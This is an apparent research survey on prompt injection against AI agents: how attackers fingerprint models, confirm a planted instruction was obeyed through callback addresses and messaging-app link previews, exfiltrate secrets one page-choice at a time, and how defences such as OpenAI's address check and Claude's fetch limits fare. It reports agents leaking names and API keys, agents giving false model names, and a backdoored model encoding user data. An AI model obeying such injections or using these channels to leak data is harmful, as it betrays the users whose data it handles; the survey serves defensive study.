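An attacker who controls a web page can plant a prompt injection in it, and some models are more likely to follow it than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the most vulnerable.

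Identifying the model is most useful to attackers whose methods work only on vulnerable models. In the same competition, attacks that beat the most resistant models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker who has one can use it on every visitor. Attacks that beat vulnerable models rarely worked on resistant ones. An attacker with only these could show the injection to the models it works on and serve other visitors a normal page, which would also make the attack harder for investigators to find.

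However, an attacker choosing a prompt injection may need to know the harness as well as the model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, took attacks that had succeeded against one coding harness and repeated them in two others with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22%) worked again.

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a hostile site could also serve an expensive model confusing pages that make it generate more text, which the user would pay for. They also suggest that a site could give false information to one company's model, and an auditor who checked the page with another model would not notice. The study identified models but did not carry out either attack.

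A service can also learn more by questioning an agent than by watching it. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, replaced the usual CAPTCHA puzzle with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer, such as picking a colour of the rainbow. In 20 attempts each, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose blue and DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose red. The service estimates how likely each model is to give each answer:

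P(answer) = (times the model chose it + 1) / (attempts + number of options)

With seven colours, the probability of "blue" is 21/27 for GPT-5.6-Luna and 1/27 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the first model is 21 times as likely to give that answer. The service multiplies the probabilities from several questions and picks the model with the highest product. Ten questions identified 25 models with 99% accuracy on average.

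Changing the harness also affected this method much less. Yan and colleagues used one set of reference answers for seven models in four harnesses, and identified the models with 94% accuracy from ten answers and 99.7% from thirty. A preference for blue probably depends less on the harness than the timing of clicks does, but it isn't fully independent of it. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, and accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 in that harness was only 67% with ten answers.

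None of the agents refused to answer the questions in these tests. But unlike a hidden script, the questions are visible to the agent and to anyone who reads its log. An agent that knew their purpose could answer at random.

### Traps that make an attacking agent describe itself

Defenders want to know which models and harnesses intruders use so that they can follow changes from one attack to the next and test their defences against the same software. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in which investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks could name the model and harness only because the attacker had accidentally exposed logs and configuration files. Normally, defenders see only the requests and commands that reach their own machines.

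Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that release something valuable only after the agent provides identifying information. One is a server that uses MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, and appears to hold passwords and keys for electricity substations. To open a session, the agent must name the model it is using in a field that looks like part of the protocol. To get the keys, it must then write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note.

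Agents often give a false name first, usually that of an older model. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six names of retired models, which the server refused, before it gave its own. The defender ignores placeholders and any name on a prepared list of commonly borrowed names, then accepts the first name left. Across three traps, this rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name given.

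If there is no usable name, a classifier counts sequences of two to five characters in the agent's writing, gives more weight to rare ones, and averages the counts across all of it. It then picks the known model whose stored average is closest.

The researchers ran 15 models in four harnesses against the traps, with tasks such as stealing data or leaving a way back in. They tested the writing classifier separately on conditions it had seen in training, on a task left out of its training data, and on a harness left out of that data.

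| Trap | Stated name only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| Change-approval desk | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| Remote login server | 84% | Not used | Not used |

The writing classifier did far better than the roughly 7% accuracy expected from guessing, but nearly all of the successful identification came from the names the models stated. This seems to conflict with what Yan and colleagues found when they asked 25 models what they were and got the exact model only 8% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as GPT-4o mini in all ten attempts.

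The most likely explanation is that a model can't reliably identify itself, but its harness has the model's name in its settings. Many of the names agents gave the traps had the form a harness uses to request a model from a provider, such as "openrouter/moonshotai/kimi-k3". The traps also rejected implausible names and let the agent try again.

An attacker can exploit this reliance on stated names by telling the agent to lie. When the researchers instructed six models to give a particular false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of the writing classifier alone fell only from 81% to 77%. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because the test used only six of the models and a task the classifier had been trained on.

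The researchers propose believing a stated name only if the defender has writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised accuracy against lying agents to 79%. But all three false names in the test belonged to models outside the researchers' collection, so the rule rejected them automatically. An attacker could still evade it by giving the name of one of the 15 models in the collection. Comparing every stated name with the writing would be a stronger check, but with a classifier this weak, it would also cast doubt on many honest answers.

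A fourth trap identifies the harness without asking the agent to name it. Some harnesses hide passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it, and they differ in which ones they hide. The trap's log contains three credentials in different formats. If the agent logs in with one that Hermes Agent would have hidden, for example, the harness is probably not Hermes Agent. The trap also leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure when the harness times out, and records whether several requests arrive at once or one at a time.

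Fixed rules based on these clues identified the right harness in 92% of runs. Most failures occurred in very short sessions. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so for that pair the experiment can't fully separate the harness's behaviour from the model's.

The same paper compared a trap that requires the agent to give its model's name with a prompt injection that tells the agent to report it. The trap obtained the correct name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection in none of 30. The agents recognised the injection, which was already published, so a newer one might do better.

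### How much each method has to know in advance

In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a third kind of user, a customer who wants to check whether a provider is supplying the model it advertises. The customer gives a coding agent small test tasks and records behavior such as whether it checks its edits and how it recovers from errors. This method is the most demanding in one respect, because the customer must control the agent and collect separate reference runs for every harness.

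The scores in the table show what happens when a model is missing from the defender's or attacker's records. They can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different models and tasks and use different measures.

| Evidence | Known models | A model not on the list | What adding a model takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions on a page (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | Average F1 of 0.73–0.79, 14 models | AUROC mostly above 0.60 | New sessions for each site and harness, then retraining |
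| Coding behaviour (Wang, Xie and colleagues) | 91–99% correct, 24 models | About 80% balanced accuracy, which weights known and unknown models equally | Reference runs in each harness |
| Multiple-choice answers (Yan and colleagues) | 99% correct after ten questions, 25 models | 90% rejected as unknown, with 20 known models and 30 questions | 50 answers to each of 30 questions |
| Writing in a trap (Pasquini and colleagues) | 36–54% correct, 15 models | Labelled as the nearest known model | A few recorded attacks |
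| Name stated in a trap (Pasquini and colleagues) | 84–90% correct, 15 models | Can be named if the agent is truthful | Nothing |

Rejecting unknown models lowers accuracy on known ones. In the multiple-choice test, the setting that rejected 90% of unknown models reduced correct identification of known models to 95%. A stricter setting rejected 94.5% of unknown models but correctly identified only 90% of known ones.

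Pasquini and colleagues call their writing classifier "open-set", by which they mean that a defender can add a model without retraining the classifier. As they describe it, the classifier always returns the closest known model, never "unknown". A defender can therefore identify a model they have never tested only if the agent names it. In a small deployment on the internet, their traps recorded an attack by what appeared to be DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in their experiments. They had no writing samples from that model to compare, so the identification is presumably based on what the agent said it was.

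## How attackers learn that a planted instruction was processed

An attacker who plants a prompt injection in a web page usually can't see the agent's screen or its conversation with the user, but can read their own server's logs. If the injection tells the agent to contact an address on that server, a request for that address can show that the agent obeyed.

### Delivery and effect

Suppose an attacker runs a hotel review site and hides an instruction on one page for AI agents to open a second page that nothing else links to. A request for the review page shows only that the server delivered the text. A request for the second page is better evidence that an agent processed the instruction, because the visitor must have found the address in the reviews.

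A request to the planted address doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction, because many crawlers collect the addresses they find in a page's code and request them later. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (Monperrus, 2026) reports a small trial that ran into this problem. For 11 days in April, pages on Monperrus's website served one of three injections, chosen at random, in white text one pixel high. Each asked the agent to request an address that contained a label for that injection, and to add the agent's own name. Excluding the researcher's own tests, the server logged 48 requests, of which 11 included a label and none included both a label and a name.

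Some requests from the crawler Bytespider included punctuation from the text around the address, so a program had evidently extracted the address without understanding the text. Requests from OpenAI's GPTBot either left the name blank or contained the placeholder that marked where the name should go. Monperrus concluded that GPTBot had obeyed all three injections, but a program that only copies addresses could have sent the same requests. Copying seems the more likely explanation for a crawler that collects training material.

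An address works better as a test if the visitor has to supply something that isn't on the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reproduces a live injection that asks an agent to request a page from an outside site and include its model's name and the sum of two numbers. An ordinary crawler can copy the address but is unlikely to add the numbers, so a correct total probably came from an agent that understood and followed the instruction, or from a curious person who found the text.

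### A separate address for each attempt

If every copy of an injection points to the same address, a request shows that one of the copies worked but not which one. An attacker can instead give each copy its own address, as a newsletter's sender gives each recipient's copy its own pixel. The attacker can then compare wordings, positions on the page or targets without seeing any of the agents' replies.

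Suppose 200 agents read one wording and another 200 read a second, and the attacker receives 12 callbacks from the first and 3 from the second. If the two worked equally well, each of the 15 callbacks would be equally likely to come from either. The chance of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2^15 ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5%. The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 12, 13, 14 or all 15 callbacks could come from one particular wording. The attacker would probably keep the first wording and test variations of it.

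With fewer callbacks, it is easy to misjudge which injection works best. The three injections in Monperrus's trial drew three, two and six labelled requests. Even if all three were equally effective, there would be about a 37% chance of one collecting at least six of the 11. The published counts also imply that four of the six requests identified the browser as Firefox, so they perhaps came from a person looking into the hidden text. Without those four, the counts are three, two and two. The trial ended early because somebody reported the injections to the site's hosting company.

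Criminals already use a separate address for each target when attacking AI systems. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy servers that the cloud security company ran with popular tools for building agents. According to Wiz, attackers sent prompts designed to make an agent run a command that looked up a hostname. Each hostname contained a random string unique to that session, so the attacker could tell from a lookup which target had run the command. Wiz calls this "blind prompt injection", after older attacks on websites whose output the attacker can't see. In the successful sessions, the attackers then installed software that mines cryptocurrency.

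Wiz did not capture the prompts, so it inferred their likely form from the processes that ran on the decoys and from published attack guides. A hostname lookup shows that the command ran, but not what triggered it. Without the prompts, it is hard to rule out that some commands ran through an ordinary software flaw, as they did in Wiz's record of attacks on another tool, LiteLLM. The attackers also sent their requests straight to exposed servers rather than planting text in a web page for an agent to find.

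### When a messaging app makes the request

When an agent posts a link in a chat, the messaging app may request the address to build a preview, so the agent doesn't have to. Willison (2024) passed on a warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that a manipulated chatbot in Slack or Discord could leak private data this way. By 2026, many people were talking to agents such as OpenClaw through messaging apps. The security company PromptArmor examined which combinations of agent and app were exposed, and its *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how the leak happens.

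Suppose a user asks OpenClaw, through Telegram, to summarise a web page that contains a hidden injection. The injection instructs the agent to include a link to the attacker's site in its reply and to write certain information into the link's address. The agent posts its summary with the link. Telegram then requests the linked page to build a preview, and the attacker's server records the full address, including whatever the agent wrote there. The user doesn't have to click anything and may not have read the reply yet.

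The messaging platform makes the request for a link preview, according to TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*. The attacker can often tell which app carried the message, because preview programs such as Slack's include their names in the request. But a request from the platform's servers doesn't reveal the user's location, so anything else the attacker learns about the user has to be in the link.

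A link can confirm that a planted instruction was processed without carrying private data. If the hidden text supplies a complete, unique address and the agent repeats it, the attacker learns that the text reached a model and came out in a reply, and roughly when. That doesn't necessarily mean the agent obeyed. An agent that spots the injection might quote the suspicious link in a warning to the user, and if the app fetches a preview of it, the attacker's log will record a request that looks like a success.

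A link that also contains the user's name or a password is much stronger evidence, because the attacker didn't know those details and the agent must have added them. It also means the attacker has stolen that information. PromptArmor shows a log from its test site in which a preview request contained a name and an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a service.

PromptArmor lets anyone test an agent on this site and report which agent and app produced a preview. Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click* lists nine of the reported pairings.

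| App | Agent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | Exposed |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Exposed |
| Discord | BoltBot | Exposed |
| Slack | Cursor's Slackbot | Exposed |
| Snapchat | SnapAI | Exposed |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | Exposed by default |
| Slack | Claude | Safer |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | Safer |
| Signal | OpenClaw, running in a Docker container | Safer |

OpenClaw and Slack both appear among the exposed pairings and the safer ones, so neither the agent nor the app determines the result alone. These are users' reports, not a controlled test, so different settings could explain some of the differences. Teams with Copilot Studio produced the largest share of the preview requests. SoftwareSeni's *The agentic browser attack surface you are not thinking about* attributes this to its wide use in companies. That doesn't mean any one Teams conversation is more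 likely to leak.

Telegram previews are on by default in OpenClaw, but users can turn them off in a settings file. PromptArmor says its test site then stops receiving the data. Slack has let developers turn off previews for the messages their apps post since at least 2024, when Rehberger recommended doing so. PromptArmor does not report a fix for the other exposed pairings of agents and messaging apps. It asks messaging companies to offer preview settings for individual chats, and agent developers to use the settings that already exist. Turning previews off prevents the automatic request, but clicking the link still sends it.

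### A page that only agents see

An attacker who runs a website can also choose which visitors receive an injection. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a "parallel-poisoned web", where a site checks whether each visitor looks like an AI agent and serves suspected agents a different page. People get the harmless version, as do security scanners that the site doesn't take for agents. Classifiers have recognised familiar agents almost perfectly in tests, which suggests that detecting agents this way is feasible.

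Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, built a small internal site with a page of programming documentation. When the server detected an agent, it served a page with an instruction to authenticate by sending the value of a particular environment variable, a setting that programs can read and where developers often keep secret keys. The page included the command to display the value. After receiving it, the server was to deliver the real documentation, so that the user would get a normal answer and have no reason to be suspicious.

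In this design, the agent's first request shows only that it received the altered page. If a later request contains the secret value, the agent must have read the instruction, looked up the value and sent it. The attacker gets confirmation and private data in the same request, and needs no separate test address.

Zychlinski tested the attack on one agent, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack "succeeded in all cases", but the paper doesn't report the number of attempts, how often the server correctly identified Cursor, or how often it misclassified a person as an agent.

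The demonstration shows that the attack was possible against those models in 2025, but it doesn't measure how often the attack would work on a public site. Cursor was an especially suitable target because it can run commands on a developer's computer. A chat assistant that fetches pages from its provider's data centre would normally have no access to that computer's environment variables. Newer models may also be more likely to detect such injections, as some models did in Pasquini and colleagues' tests.

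Zychlinski didn't compare the hidden page with one that every visitor could see. There is little reason to think hiding it made the agents more obedient, since an agent can't tell what other visitors receive. Hiding it helps the attacker because a user who later opens the address to check what happened sees a normal page.

Zychlinski suggests that security companies could look for such sites with crawlers that imitate agents, or with decoy agents that raise an alarm when a site asks for data it shouldn't need. Zychlinski also suggests that agents randomise their browser details to avoid recognition, but this could backfire, as some disguises did in Fayolle and colleagues' tests.

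### What researchers have found on public pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched October 2025 pages from 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public web archive, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections. They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan machines connected to the internet, then grouped matches with similar text and context and reviewed the groups by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

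Some of these do contain requests for callbacks. The table gives the number of injections in four of the study's categories, which can overlap. The last column is an inference from the requests in each kind of injection.

| What the injection asks for | Number | How its author could learn that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or corrupted output | 8,469 | Only if the output turns up where the author can see it |
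| A set phrase or other sign in the response | 2,499 | The phrase appears in a form, forum post or job application |
| Contact with an outside address, or another revealing action | 598 | The request or action itself |
| The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or other secrets | 13 | The data arrives, for instance by email |

The 598 injections that ask for contact or another revealing action come from only 41 pages on 18 hosts. Khodayari and colleagues classify them as defensive because they seem designed to detect bots rather than prepare an attack. They include the request for a model's name and a sum. The 13 attempts to steal data come from ten hosts. Some ask the agent to email its instructions or keys to a given address, so the attacker would learn from the email that the injection had worked, even if the agent made no web request.

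Callbacks therefore exist on public pages, but there is little evidence that attackers routinely plant them there. Google searched Common Crawl and found only a few attempts at data theft. Its example came from a site owner who was apparently experimenting, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but doesn't give the counts, so the increase may amount to only a few pages.

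One injection in Google's study directs AI readers to a second page that sends an endless stream of text, probably to waste their resources. It could also produce callbacks, even if its author didn't plan to collect them, because any request for that page would appear in the site's log. If only the injection mentions the page's address, a request would be evidence that the injection had an effect.

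Attackers can sometimes tell from the outcome whether a planted instruction worked. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. If the advertisement appeared, its author would know that it had passed review, but not which attempt had worked or whether any had been necessary. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against an advertising checker in actual use.

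Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, suggests that one of ten live injections may be a probe to find vulnerable systems before a more harmful attack. The evidence is that several sites seem to share its template, which could equally mean that people copied a popular joke. Another injection asks for a poem about corn, which Sewani interprets as a way to confirm success. The user would see the poem, but the page's author normally wouldn't. An injection that tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal would be easier to confirm, because its author would notice the money.

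These studies could easily miss the most careful attackers. If a page shows its injection only to agents, Common Crawl's ordinary crawler would receive the harmless version. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, mostly in English, and Google also started from popular ones, but an injection can produce a callback without such a phrase. One of Monperrus's three injections directed agents to a fuller profile of the site's author. It read like ordinary website text, so a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would probably have missed it.

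### When no callback arrives

If an attacker receives no callbacks, the injection may have failed on a model or may never have reached one. More than half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in the headers sent with a server's reply. A tool that extracts only the page's text would discard these. Truncating or summarising the page can also remove injected text from it. A site that tries to recognise agents serves the harmless page to an agent that passes for a person.

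Even if the text reaches the model, the model may follow it so rarely that the attacker sees nothing for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the injections they had found and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML. Part of the difference came from errors, which ended 20.3% of the HTML runs because many of the pages were too long for the models.

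Suppose an injection works on 1% of visits, independently each time. The chance of receiving no callback from 100 visits is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If an injection triggered a callback on 1% of visits, the attacker would need about 300 visits before the chance of seeing no callback fell to 5%. The 1% is only an illustration, because the summary tests measured changed answers, not web requests. But an attacker who gave up after a few dozen visits could easily abandon an injection that sometimes works.

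An injection can also succeed without causing a request. An agent might follow an instruction to recommend the attacker's product but ignore one to open a link. It might store the planted text in its memory and act on it weeks later, when the attacker is no longer watching the log. In a messaging app with previews turned off, the agent might write the attacker's link, but no request follows unless the user clicks it.

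An attacker may see no callback even when the model follows the planted instruction, because other software can block the request. Wiz advises companies to block outgoing connections from their AI servers where they can, although a hostname lookup may still get through. Claude's fetch tool refuses addresses that the model has made up, so an instruction to build a link out of private data should fail even if the model follows it. Willison (2026) reported in July that the researcher Ayush Paul had found a flaw in this protection. OpenAI also checks addresses before its agents load them automatically.

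## OpenAI's rule for which addresses an agent may load

In early 2023, an attacker could steal part of a ChatGPT conversation by getting the chatbot to display an image. ChatGPT formats its replies in Markdown, a simple notation in which one line of text can load an image from any web address. The attacker could use a prompt injection to make the model add an image to its reply and include private data, such as the user's email address, in the image's web address. The image then worked like a tracking pixel, except that the model filled in the identifier. When the app requested the image, the attacker's server logged the whole web address, including the stolen data.

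Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in April 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, and Microsoft responded in May by generally preventing images from loading, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. OpenAI released a first fix in December 2023 and published a stricter rule in January 2026. It designed the rule to stop data leaks, but the rule probably blocks many tracking pixels too.

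### The first fix

The 2023 fix still allowed images from outside sites. Before showing one, ChatGPT's web app sent its address to an OpenAI service called url_safe, which classified it as safe or unsafe. OpenAI didn't explain how this classification worked. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports a quick test with 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit. Nine loaded, and Rehberger sent the word "hi" to an outside server one letter at a time.

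The iPhone app didn't run the check, so the original attack still worked there. Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" and expected attackers to get around it by hiding data in file names or subdomains.

### Why lists of trusted sites fail

A simpler safeguard, letting an agent load addresses only from well-known sites, can be bypassed if it checks only the first site's name. A website can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the visitor's software to request a different address. An attacker can therefore route a request through a trusted site to their own server.

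Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that the url_safe service approved every address on bing.com, including the links in Bing's search results, which forward the visitor to the listed site. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, used the Bing links to their own sites, and ChatGPT loaded images through them. OpenAI had not fixed the flaw when Tenable published it. Rehberger had reported several other bypasses in October 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. Rehberger later wrote that changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated.

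A trusted site can also leak data without a redirect if outsiders can collect data there. Willison has gathered several examples. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and an injection used an image request to submit the contents of dozens of emails to an attacker's form. Anthropic's Claude Cowork restricted outgoing traffic to a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's own service for developers, so an injection could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data.

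People also use far more sites than any strict list can cover, and OpenAI argues that frequent warnings about harmless pages teach users to click through without thinking.

### Matching the exact address

The January 2026 rule, set out in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), applies to whole addresses rather than sites. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public addresses and has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before an agent automatically loads an address, OpenAI's software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's index.

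If the software finds a match, the agent can load the address. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The warning shows the address and lets the user copy or open it. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also accepts any address the user typed into the chat.

The reasoning is that an address the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain something a user told ChatGPT in private, though people sometimes post private links in public by mistake. An attacker who gets the model to write a password into an address can no longer expect the agent to load it, because the crawler won't have seen that address.

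The rule also deals with the most dangerous redirects. Suppose a trusted site forwards visitors to whatever destination appears at the end of its own address. If an injection makes the agent add a user's name to that destination, the whole address is new and matches nothing in the index, even though the site is trusted. A redirect already in the index could still take the agent to an attacker's server, but the address would contain nothing the agent had added.

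OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the mechanism, now called Safe Url, also covers navigation and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because the model refuses to pass on the secret.

### A logo and a tracking pixel

Suppose the shop from the newsletter example has two images on its server. One is the logo on its home page, and the other is the pixel in a single customer's copy of the newsletter.

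```
https://shop.example/images/logo.png
https://shop.example/open/r-58213.gif
```

The crawler has probably come across the logo, so an agent can load it without asking. The crawler has probably never seen the pixel's address, which exists only in one customer's mailbox and the shop's own records. Under the rule, the software should hold back the request for the pixel, and the shop would record no open even if the agent had read the whole newsletter.

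This is an inference from how the rule works, because OpenAI presents the rule as a protection against data leaks and doesn't discuss tracking pixels. But the software can't distinguish whether r-58213 is a customer number that the shop chose or a secret that the model encoded, so it has to treat both as suspect.

The rule would still let some pixels load. If a shop uses the same pixel address for every visitor to a public page, the crawler may have already recorded it. The rule also may not cover every image on a page that an agent opens in a browser. For Atlas, OpenAI mentions navigation and bookmarks but not the images that a page loads automatically. If Atlas opens the newsletter in Gmail's ordinary web page, Gmail's proxy might request the pixel as usual.

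The rule should affect canary links in the same way. If a company plants a unique link in a confidential file, ChatGPT would probably not load it automatically, so the company would get no alert. The company could make the address public and wait for OpenAI's crawler to find it, but other crawlers would then find it too, and each of their visits would set off a false alarm.

### What a choice among public pages can reveal

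Under the rule, the agent's visits to public pages still appear in the page owners' logs. An attacker who owns several indexed pages can also learn something about the user by seeing which page the agent opens. For example, an injection might tell the agent to open one page if the user works in sales and another if the user works in finance.

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much such a choice can convey. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A choice among N addresses conveys at most log₂ N bits, so for 32 addresses the limit is

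log₂ 32 = 5 bits

Five bits are enough to identify which of 32 departments someone works in, but not to convey a good password. A random 12-character password of digits and upper- and lowercase letters contains 12 × log₂ 62 ≈ 71 bits, so the agent would need at least 15 visits to pass it on. It might need more, since it can make mistakes and other ChatGPT users may open the same pages at the same time.

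An address that the model can write freely holds far more data than a choice among public pages. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a model with a hidden backdoor that encodes a user's details as Base64url and puts them in a request that resembles an ordinary search. Base64url uses 64 different characters, so each character holds six bits and 200 characters hold 1,200. A choice among 32 public pages sends five bits per visit, so sending the same amount that way would take 240 visits.

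Rehberger had already described a method that uses one address per letter in 2023, and after the new rule came out he wrote that the method could still work. Anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. An attacker could also use thousands of pages and explain in the injection what each one stands for. With 1,024 pages, each visit could convey ten bits.

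Rehberger suggests two related defences, which OpenAI may already use. ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refuse to open the same address twice in one session. If the agent tried to spell "anna", the attacker's server would then see only one request for "a" and one for "n".

A calculation suggests that these defences would work less well against an attacker who planned for them. In five visits to 32 pages, an agent that can repeat pages can convey up to 25 bits. Without repeats, the number of possible sequences is

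32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,165,120

which is still about 24.5 bits. The attacker would only have to avoid codes that need the same page twice, for example by giving each common letter several pages. Losing the order of the visits would do more damage. Rehberger notes that requests may arrive out of order, and the attacker would then know only which five pages the agent had opened, or about 17.6 bits. A limit on the number of visits would restrict any code, however clever. In 2023 Rehberger proposed allowing only one image, or a handful, in each reply.

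Rehberger also worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the address check, or may forget to use it in a new feature. The iPhone app's lack of protection in 2023 was an early example. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API logs unpatched data exfiltration* describes a similar gap in the site where app developers inspect the responses their apps receive from OpenAI's models. An app could refuse to display a malicious image and flag the response for review, but the image would load when the developer opened the log.

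OpenAI claims only that the check helps protect against data leaking unnoticed through the address. The check does not make a page trustworthy or stop the page from misleading the agent.

### Claude's restrictions and the flaw in them

OpenAI checks whether an address is public, whereas Anthropic limits which addresses Claude may load based on where Claude found them. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) found that the Claude app's fetch tool accepted an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already fetched linked to it. When Paul asked Claude to visit an address ending in the user's name, the request failed.

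The version for developers had similar rules and also accepted addresses returned by the developer's own tools. Anthropic limits addresses there to 250 characters. Developers can restrict fetches to chosen sites or cap their number, but there is no cap by default. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises against using the tool where Claude handles both sensitive data and untrusted content.

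This approach seems less likely than OpenAI's to stop a callback from a planted link. Suppose a developer's tool passes Claude the text of an email containing a link unique to one recipient. Claude may fetch the link because it appeared in a tool result, whereas an agent under OpenAI's rule would need the user's approval because the link isn't public. Willison also pointed out in 2025 that many apps paste outside content into the user's message, which makes an attacker's link look as if the user had supplied it. In both cases the attacker learns of the visit, but the address can't carry private data because it was written before the conversation began.

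Paul found that letting Claude follow links on fetched pages allowed private data to escape. Paul's site offered Claude a set of links, each leading to a page with another set, and Claude's choices spelled out a name. The tool allowed every step because Claude followed only links it had seen. Blunt prompt injections had proved unreliable, so Paul disguised the request as a routine security check. Claude revealed to the site Paul's name, employer and home town, which it knew from its memory of earlier chats.

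One of Paul's prototypes had 27 links on each page, for 26 letters and a hyphen, so each choice could convey up to log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, about as much as a choice among 27 indexed pages. But the server created new pages as Claude went along, so Claude never had to visit the same address twice. OpenAI's rule would have made this version much harder, because a ten-character name has about 206 trillion possible addresses and no crawler could have recorded more than a tiny share of them.

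Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and that the company has since fixed it. The fetch tool no longer follows links it finds in the pages it fetches. This makes Claude less able to browse from page to page on its own. A unique link planted in a public web page is also less likely to produce a callback from Claude, even if Claude reads the page.

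### Other ways to limit what a request reveals

The table compares these rules with four other measures. The entries about pixels are inferences from how each measure works, on the assumption that each recipient's pixel has its own address.

| Measure | Does the pixel load? | What the owner of a page or image can still learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's address check | Probably not automatically | That an agent visited a public page, and which one | New and private links need approval |
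| Claude's fetch restrictions | No, because the tool accepts only text and PDFs | That Claude visited a page it was allowed to fetch | Claude can't follow links on a page |
| Loading no images | No | Visits to the pages themselves | Users see no pictures |
| Fetching through a proxy | Yes | The time and everything in the address | Hides only where the user is |
| Reading only stored copies | No | Nothing about later reading | Pages may be old or missing |
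| Asking the user | Only if the user agrees | Whatever the user allows | Interruptions and careless approval |

Blocking images is the simplest measure and would have stopped the original ChatGPT attack, but it doesn't protect an agent that can open web pages. A proxy like Gmail's hides the user's IP address but passes on the image's URL, so an attacker would still receive any password the model wrote into that URL.

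Stored copies offer stronger protection. OpenAI uses them in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that it launched for organisations in February 2026 and began offering to personal accounts in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only saved pages, so "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network", according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). If an agent chooses one of 32 saved pages, their owner cannot learn from that choice which page it read, or that it read any of them.

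OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists several drawbacks to this protection: out-of-date search results, missing images, and the loss of Deep Research and agent mode. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI says it can't guarantee that no data will escape. Researchers at the security company Check Point bypassed the setting through another feature of the app, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

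Asking the user keeps more features available, but it relies on the user understanding the request. A person may notice their own name in an address, but probably won't recognise it if it is encoded in Base64url. OpenAI says Safe Url can show the user the information the request would send, which should help if the software identifies it correctly. Seeing a code such as r-58213 still doesn't tell the user what it means to the site that receives it. If the customer approves the request, the pixel loads and the shop records an open.

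## Decoy credentials and prompts that exposed real intruders

OpenAI's address check can stop an agent from loading a planted link, in which case the link's owner learns nothing. A decoy credential doesn't require a page load, because the alert comes from the service the credential appears to unlock.

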